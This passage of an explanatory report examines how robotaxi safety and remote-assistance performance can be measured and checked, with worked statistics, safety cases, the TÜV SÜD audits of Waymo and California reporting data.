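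Estimating how much safer a car is takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement on human drivers: RAND's 5 billion for a 20% improvement, Volvo's 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye's 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticizes all three for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With three crashes, the bell curve gives a range from about −0.4 to 6.4, although a negative number is impossible, while an exact calculation gives 0.6 to 8.8. This inaccuracy matters less at 5 billion miles, where a fleet with human drivers' fatal crash rate would have about 50 fatal crashes and the two methods nearly agree.

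Mileage is a smaller obstacle now than in 2016. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, its fleet would drive 300 million miles in about 75 weeks, but its software would change during that time. With monthly updates, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and driving that far without a fatal crash shows only that fatal crashes are rarer than about 17 per 100 million miles. An analyst can combine the miles from different versions by assuming that no update made the cars worse. That assumption needs checking because, after Waymo's August 2025 release, some of its cars waiting at stopped school buses set off too early.

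The rule of three also ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to a developer's existing confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions. For example, suppose earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a car averages 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it averages 2. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, the confidence rises to about 98%. If the earlier tests had justified only 50% confidence, it would rise to 82%. The 98% is justified only if the original 90% was, which depends on the quality of the earlier tests.

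Developers do not appear to have a standard way to validate performance. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that developers combine requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgment. Two participants described data saturation, going ahead once they have enough driving data and the car's behavior stays consistent with expectations, though one of them stressed how hard it is to say how much is enough. This method can miss problems that take time to appear. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars crossed dark signals for about five hours without notable trouble before requests for remote assistance surged, so an engineer watching for surprises might have stopped after four hours and missed the surge.

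### Replaying requests

Other methods need far fewer miles because they examine the decisions that come before a crash. The most direct way to learn whether a car needed help is to work out what it would have done alone. RAND noted in 2016 that developers could do this after a safety driver took over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Engineers also simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, and found 29 more contacts that a count of actual contacts alone would have missed.

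An operator can apply the same method to remote requests by taking a random sample, running each scene with the software version that sent the request, and recording whether the car's own plan was right. In the invented fleet that needed help in 90 of its 1,000 requests, a sample of 400 would contain about 36 of these, and the estimated range for the true share would be roughly 6% to 12%. Reviewers should not see the agent's answer first, because they may judge the car's plan by whether the agent agreed with it.

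Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that without expert manual review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the remote help it received. That uncertainty is a good reason to do the review. At ten minutes per stop, an expert could review all 1,593 long stops during the power cut in about 265 hours. Reviewing a whole quarter's stops would take about 27,000 hours, but a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of unnecessary help to within five percentage points.

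Replay works less well when the car had no plan. Without help, a car waiting at a dark traffic signal may have kept waiting, and the harm would depend on who was behind it. The biggest gap is that replaying requests covers only scenes in which the car requested help.

### Reviewing miles without a request

To find hazards that a car missed, someone has to review driving in which it didn't ask for help. The invented fleet makes 10 wrong plans in 100,000 miles without asking for help, so a reviewer who watched 1,000 randomly chosen miles would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to watch 30,000 miles without finding any such plans to show that they are rarer than one in 10,000 miles. At 12 mph, that is 2,500 hours of recordings, which would cost $75,000 to review at $30 an hour. That is a substantial expense for a small developer but a minor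 one for a company whose cars cover 30,000 miles in an hour or two.

Reviewers can save time by looking more closely at places where mistakes are likely, such as construction zones, emergency scenes and stopped buses. Suppose software selects 5,000 of the fleet's 100,000 miles, and these contain 8 of the 10 wrong plans. Reviewers could find those 8 in about 420 hours. They would still need to sample the other 95,000 miles, since the selection software may overlook the same hazards as the driving software. If they watched 10,000 of those miles and found nothing, as many as 28 wrong plans could remain, although the true number is 2.

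Reports from outside the company help because they don't depend on what the car noticed. The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other reports, including the notices of noncompliance that police issue for traffic violations. An operator could check how many of these violations its own review found. If police reported 20 and the review flagged only 5 of them, the review would be missing many violations. Police notices are a biased sample too, since officers are more likely to see a car on a busy street at noon than on an empty one at night.

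### Testing agents with known answers

Replay can show whether a car needed help, but an operator also has to know how often its agents give the wrong answer. The operator could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal queue, without sending their responses to a car. If agents answered 1,500 such questions without a mistake, the rule of three would put their error rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

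If each agent answers 60 questions an hour and one question in every 100 is a test, 1,500 tests take 2,500 agent-hours. Nine agents on duty around the clock would complete them in about 12 days. One agent would need more than a year, so the method can measure a team's performance much sooner than an individual agent's.

The mix of test scenes matters more than their number. If only 15 of the 1,500 scenes contained a bad plan, an agent who approved everything would score 99%, and a perfect score would show only that the team misses fewer than about 18% of bad plans. Including more bad plans makes the estimate more precise, but people find things more reliably when they are common, so the test would no longer measure how well agents catch rare bad plans. Agents may also learn to recognize old recordings. An operator can reduce this problem by using recent scenes from the same streets, and it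 should suspend the tests when real cars are waiting.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe other checks. Tesla's letter describes random audits in which experienced staff judge whether an agent took the right action. Waymo's team leads use a sample of events in monthly coaching, and the company also trains agents on recordings of real events. May Mobility's managers watch agents during live shifts, and the company turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Zoox writes that it regularly tests and audits its agents but doesn't explain how. None of the letters mentions using hidden questions with known answers during live work.

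Auditing real answers is useful, but the sample rarely includes the cases that matter most. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, an auditor who checks 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing one. The auditor may also see the same poor image as the agent and make the same mistake. In a prepared test, the operator can establish the right answer from later footage or a better camera angle.

### Trying different thresholds

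To find out whether it can safely cut its requests, an operator has to compare outcomes at different thresholds. In the earlier example of three request policies, a car that asked only in hard scenes made 56 errors per million miles, and one that also asked in medium scenes made 29. If an operator drove a million miles under each policy, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With a tenth of the miles, the operator would expect about 6 errors under the first policy and 3 under the second, which would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

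Testing the less cautious policy on passengers would be hard to justify, so the operator could use safety drivers. At 12 mph, two million miles would take about 167,000 hours and cost $5 million at $30 an hour. The two policies differ only in the 9,000 medium scenes, so simulating those scenes under both would be much cheaper. The simulation would find 45 errors without requests and 18 with them if the simulated agents made as many mistakes as real ones.

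Both kinds of trial have limits. A safety driver who takes over early may prevent a crash, but the operator then can't observe whether the car would have recovered and has to simulate what would have happened. A small trial also can't reproduce a long queue of requests for remote help, in which each extra request delays the others, so a threshold that works with 20 test cars may fail with 2,000.

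An operator could test the queue separately in a drill by replaying the requests recorded on December 20, 2025 to its agents at their original pace, scaled up to match its current fleet, and measuring the wait times. After the power cut, Koopman said regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A drill would supply part of that proof, though an earthquake could also cut the cars' connections and block the roads that crews use.

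### Checking near misses against crashes

Near misses happen far more often than crashes, so they can reveal a change in safety sooner. Engineers count events such as hard braking, or calculate the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The commission gave a similar reason for collecting details of citations and complaints, which it thought might warn of problems before a more serious incident.

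A near-miss measure such as hard braking is valid only if it rises and falls with crashes. If hard braking tracked collisions perfectly, a software release that cut it by 20% would also cut Waymo's California collisions from about 200 a quarter to about 160. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so comparing one quarter before the release with one after might be just enough to check. If serious crashes fell from 10 a quarter to 8, the same check would take many years. An operator can therefore check a near-miss measure against minor collisions fairly quickly, but it has to assume that serious crashes follow the same pattern.

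Infrequent hard braking doesn't always mean that a car detects hazards early. A car doesn't brake for a hazard it fails to detect, so a Waymo car that drove between cones into a closed lane may have recorded a smooth trip. Engineers can also make the software brake more gently without making it detect hazards any earlier. Hard braking would then become rarer while the time to collision got shorter, so an operator should track both.

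An operator could test its intervention rate the same way, by checking whether software versions and times of day with more requests per mile also had more collisions on similar roads.

### Safety cases and their indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Its main claim might be that a robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix. That claim rests on narrower ones, for instance that cars ask for help when they need it and that agents answer correctly, and each narrower claim needs evidence.

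UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, describes what a safety case should cover but sets no pass mark for driving. It also asks developers to define safety performance indicators, each of which links a measurement and a limit to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its agents are wrong less than 0.2% of the time, but they get 12 of 1,500 test questions wrong. That is 0.8%, so the claim is false. The company has to find out why and then change its operations or its argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

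The intervention rate works well in this scheme as an indicator for a claim about staffing. If a company argues that nine agents can answer 98% of requests within ten seconds, and the argument assumes 600 requests an hour, a rise to 900 undermines the argument. The rate can't support the claim that cars request help whenever they need it, because a car that misses a hazard doesn't request help with it.

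A case needs limits for particular situations as well as for the whole fleet. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria, which developers check with statistics from real operation, from criteria for individual scenarios. Waymo's record shows why both are necessary. Its overall crash figures are good, but its cars still passed school buses and entered construction zones. The paper also calls for confidence that the risk in scenarios nobody has thought of yet is low enough. Randomly reviewing miles without requests is one of the few ways to look for such scenarios before they cause harm.

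*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring after a release shows whether the cars are meeting the metrics on which Waymo based its approval. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo links each hazard to indicators and acceptance criteria, covering things like avoided incidents, completed trips and compliance with driving rules. It treats these criteria as predictions until the cars are in service. The approach is sensible, but outsiders need the predicted and actual values to judge how well it works.

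It is unclear whether anyone outside Waymo has verified a full safety case and published the result. When a member of a system-safety mailing list asked about this, Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, replied that he didn't know (Ladkin, 2025, *Waymo cars coming to London*). His reply suggests that such a document, if one exists, is probably not widely known in his field.

### What the TÜV SÜD audit covered

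TÜV SÜD separately audited Waymo's remote assistance and safety case programs in 2025. Waymo (2025) reports that the remote assistance auditors examined training and working practices, spent several days at a remote assistance site, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry consortium's guidance. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo adds that this audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

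For the second audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's written policies for making claims, identifying evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. It compared the program with the consortium's guidance on safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit covered how Waymo builds its argument, but a company could follow such a process carefully and still base a claim on a test that missed an important hazard.

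Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions an error rate for agents, a sample of answers that the auditors judged for themselves, a replay of requests, or any other test of outcomes. The auditors may have seen such evidence during their visit, but Waymo doesn't claim that they measured outcomes. The audit is good evidence that Waymo had suitable procedures and that staff followed them while the auditors were there, but little evidence of how often the procedures produced the right answer. About two months after Waymo announced the audit result, an agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, which is consistent with the published account of the audit.

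In its 2024 review of how Waymo's cars deal with first responders, TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of whether the cars recognized officers' instructions and could handle accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). An auditor could test remote assistance in a similar way by giving agents its own recorded scenes during a normal shift and publishing the share they got right.

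### What outsiders can obtain now

The main federal source of crash data is NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The California Public Utilities Commission wrote in 2024 that the order covers collisions with injury or property damage if the ADS was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. A crash shortly after a remote driver took over would count, but one several minutes into a remote maneuver might not. Zoox wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that it follows the third amended version of the order and does not ask NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so the public descriptions would show any role its agents played.

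The closest public substitute for an intervention rate is the California commission's data on stoppage events. Reports on individual stops cover only those of two minutes or more, but monthly fleet totals cover stops of 30 seconds or more. Companies must also report the average and median time to get moving again and the share of cars that people had to remove. Each stop is timed from when the car first stops, even if it was only stopping for a red light.

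The individual reports include details that a simple rate leaves out. Companies must state whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk, an intersection, a transit vehicle or emergency responders. They must also report whether a passenger was on board, whether the trip reached its destination, and whether remote guidance or a person at the scene ended the stop. An analyst could use these fields to distinguish a stop at the curb from one in front of a fire station.

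Much of this is hard to see. Platform Aeronaut, which indexes the filings, notes that companies may redact trip details or entire tables of numbers while the commission reviews their confidentiality claims. When Waymo disclosed its stops during the power cut, it said it still claimed confidentiality for fleet-level stoppage data. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* describes the fields for severe injuries and deaths as heavily redacted.

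An outsider can calculate a stoppage rate from Zoox's filing for the second quarter of 2026 but can't use it to rank Zoox against Waymo. Platform Aeronaut counts 935 stoppage incidents and 50,433 trip records for Zoox's driverless cars, or about 1.9 incidents per 100 records. Waymo had roughly 3.3 remote assistance stops per 100 rides that quarter. The commission's trip reports include rides that a company failed to provide, which would make Zoox's figure too low. The two companies also drove in different areas and had different amounts of empty driving. The figures are still a reason to ask both companies more questions.

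Some services don't appear in the data. Tesla offers its California rides under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, which carries none of Waymo's reporting duties, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. The commission's deputy executive director, Pat Tsen, said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state.

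Cities keep their own records, but these are incomplete. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, submitted comments to the commission on behalf of the city's emergency services. It acknowledged that the city's records couldn't fully show how the cars had affected emergency response during the power cut, but cited three events that directly affected the fire department. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which first responders moved its cars by hand. Both counts could be correct, because a car can delay a fire crew without anybody moving it.

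California law also requires companies that run cars with nobody on board to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. These requirements took effect on July 1, 2026 under existing law, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 1246, a 2026 bill. Publishing the waiting time on that phone line would be useful, given the 53-minute hold during the power cut.

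### Figures that would make a rate interpretable

A company could make its rate much more informative by publishing a few other figures with it. The table compares two invented operators whose cars each drove 100,000 miles on similar roads and sent one request every 200 miles.

| Figure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | 5 | 5 |
| Answered sessions per 1,000 miles | 2 | 2 |
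| Requests in which the car's own plan was wrong, from replay | 9% | 12% |
| Wrong plans without a request per 100,000 miles, from random review | 5 | 40 |
| Agents' mistakes in 1,500 test questions | 0 | 0 |
| Requests that waited over ten seconds in the busiest hour | 4% | 30% |
| Stops of two minutes or more that blocked traffic | 3 | 11 |
| Cars that somebody had to recover on site | 1 | 6 |
| Last change to the threshold or counting rule | None this year | March |

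The rates are identical, but Operator B's cars miss eight times as many hazards, and its agents fall behind at busy times. The change in March suggests B may have raised its threshold. A published version would also need to include the number of miles reviewed, because B's 40 would be only an estimate. If reviewers watched 20,000 of each fleet's miles, they would expect to find one wrong plan at A and eight at B. Those counts would be enough to suggest a difference but too small to measure it well.

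Companies have objected to publishing such figures. When the commission was writing its rules, San Francisco suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be helpful, even if many calls did not indicate a problem. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stopped cars that somebody had to retrieve. Waymo and the industry's trade association later warned that data on routine driving could mislead the public. The commission called this concern premature because it could decide later how much to publish and in what form. A request count alone probably would mislead people, but the table avoids this by also showing how many of the requests mattered.

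The trade-secret objection is stronger for some figures than for others. Requests per mile could help a competitor estimate staffing costs, as Waymo fears. The share of test questions that agents answered correctly would reveal much less about how the software works. A company could publish that share immediately and its request rate a year later. Alternatively, an independent auditor could check the confidential numbers and publish only whether they met a stated limit.

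Publication could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that reviews more miles finds more wrong plans, and lawyers could use those findings against it after a crash. If regulators or customers favored the company with the fewest known mistakes, companies could most easily improve their results by reviewing fewer miles or choosing easier test questions. A regulator could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum number of reviewed miles and having an outside body choose the sample and write the questions. This would cost more than letting companies test themselves, and the outside body would need access to recordings of public streets, which raises privacy questions.
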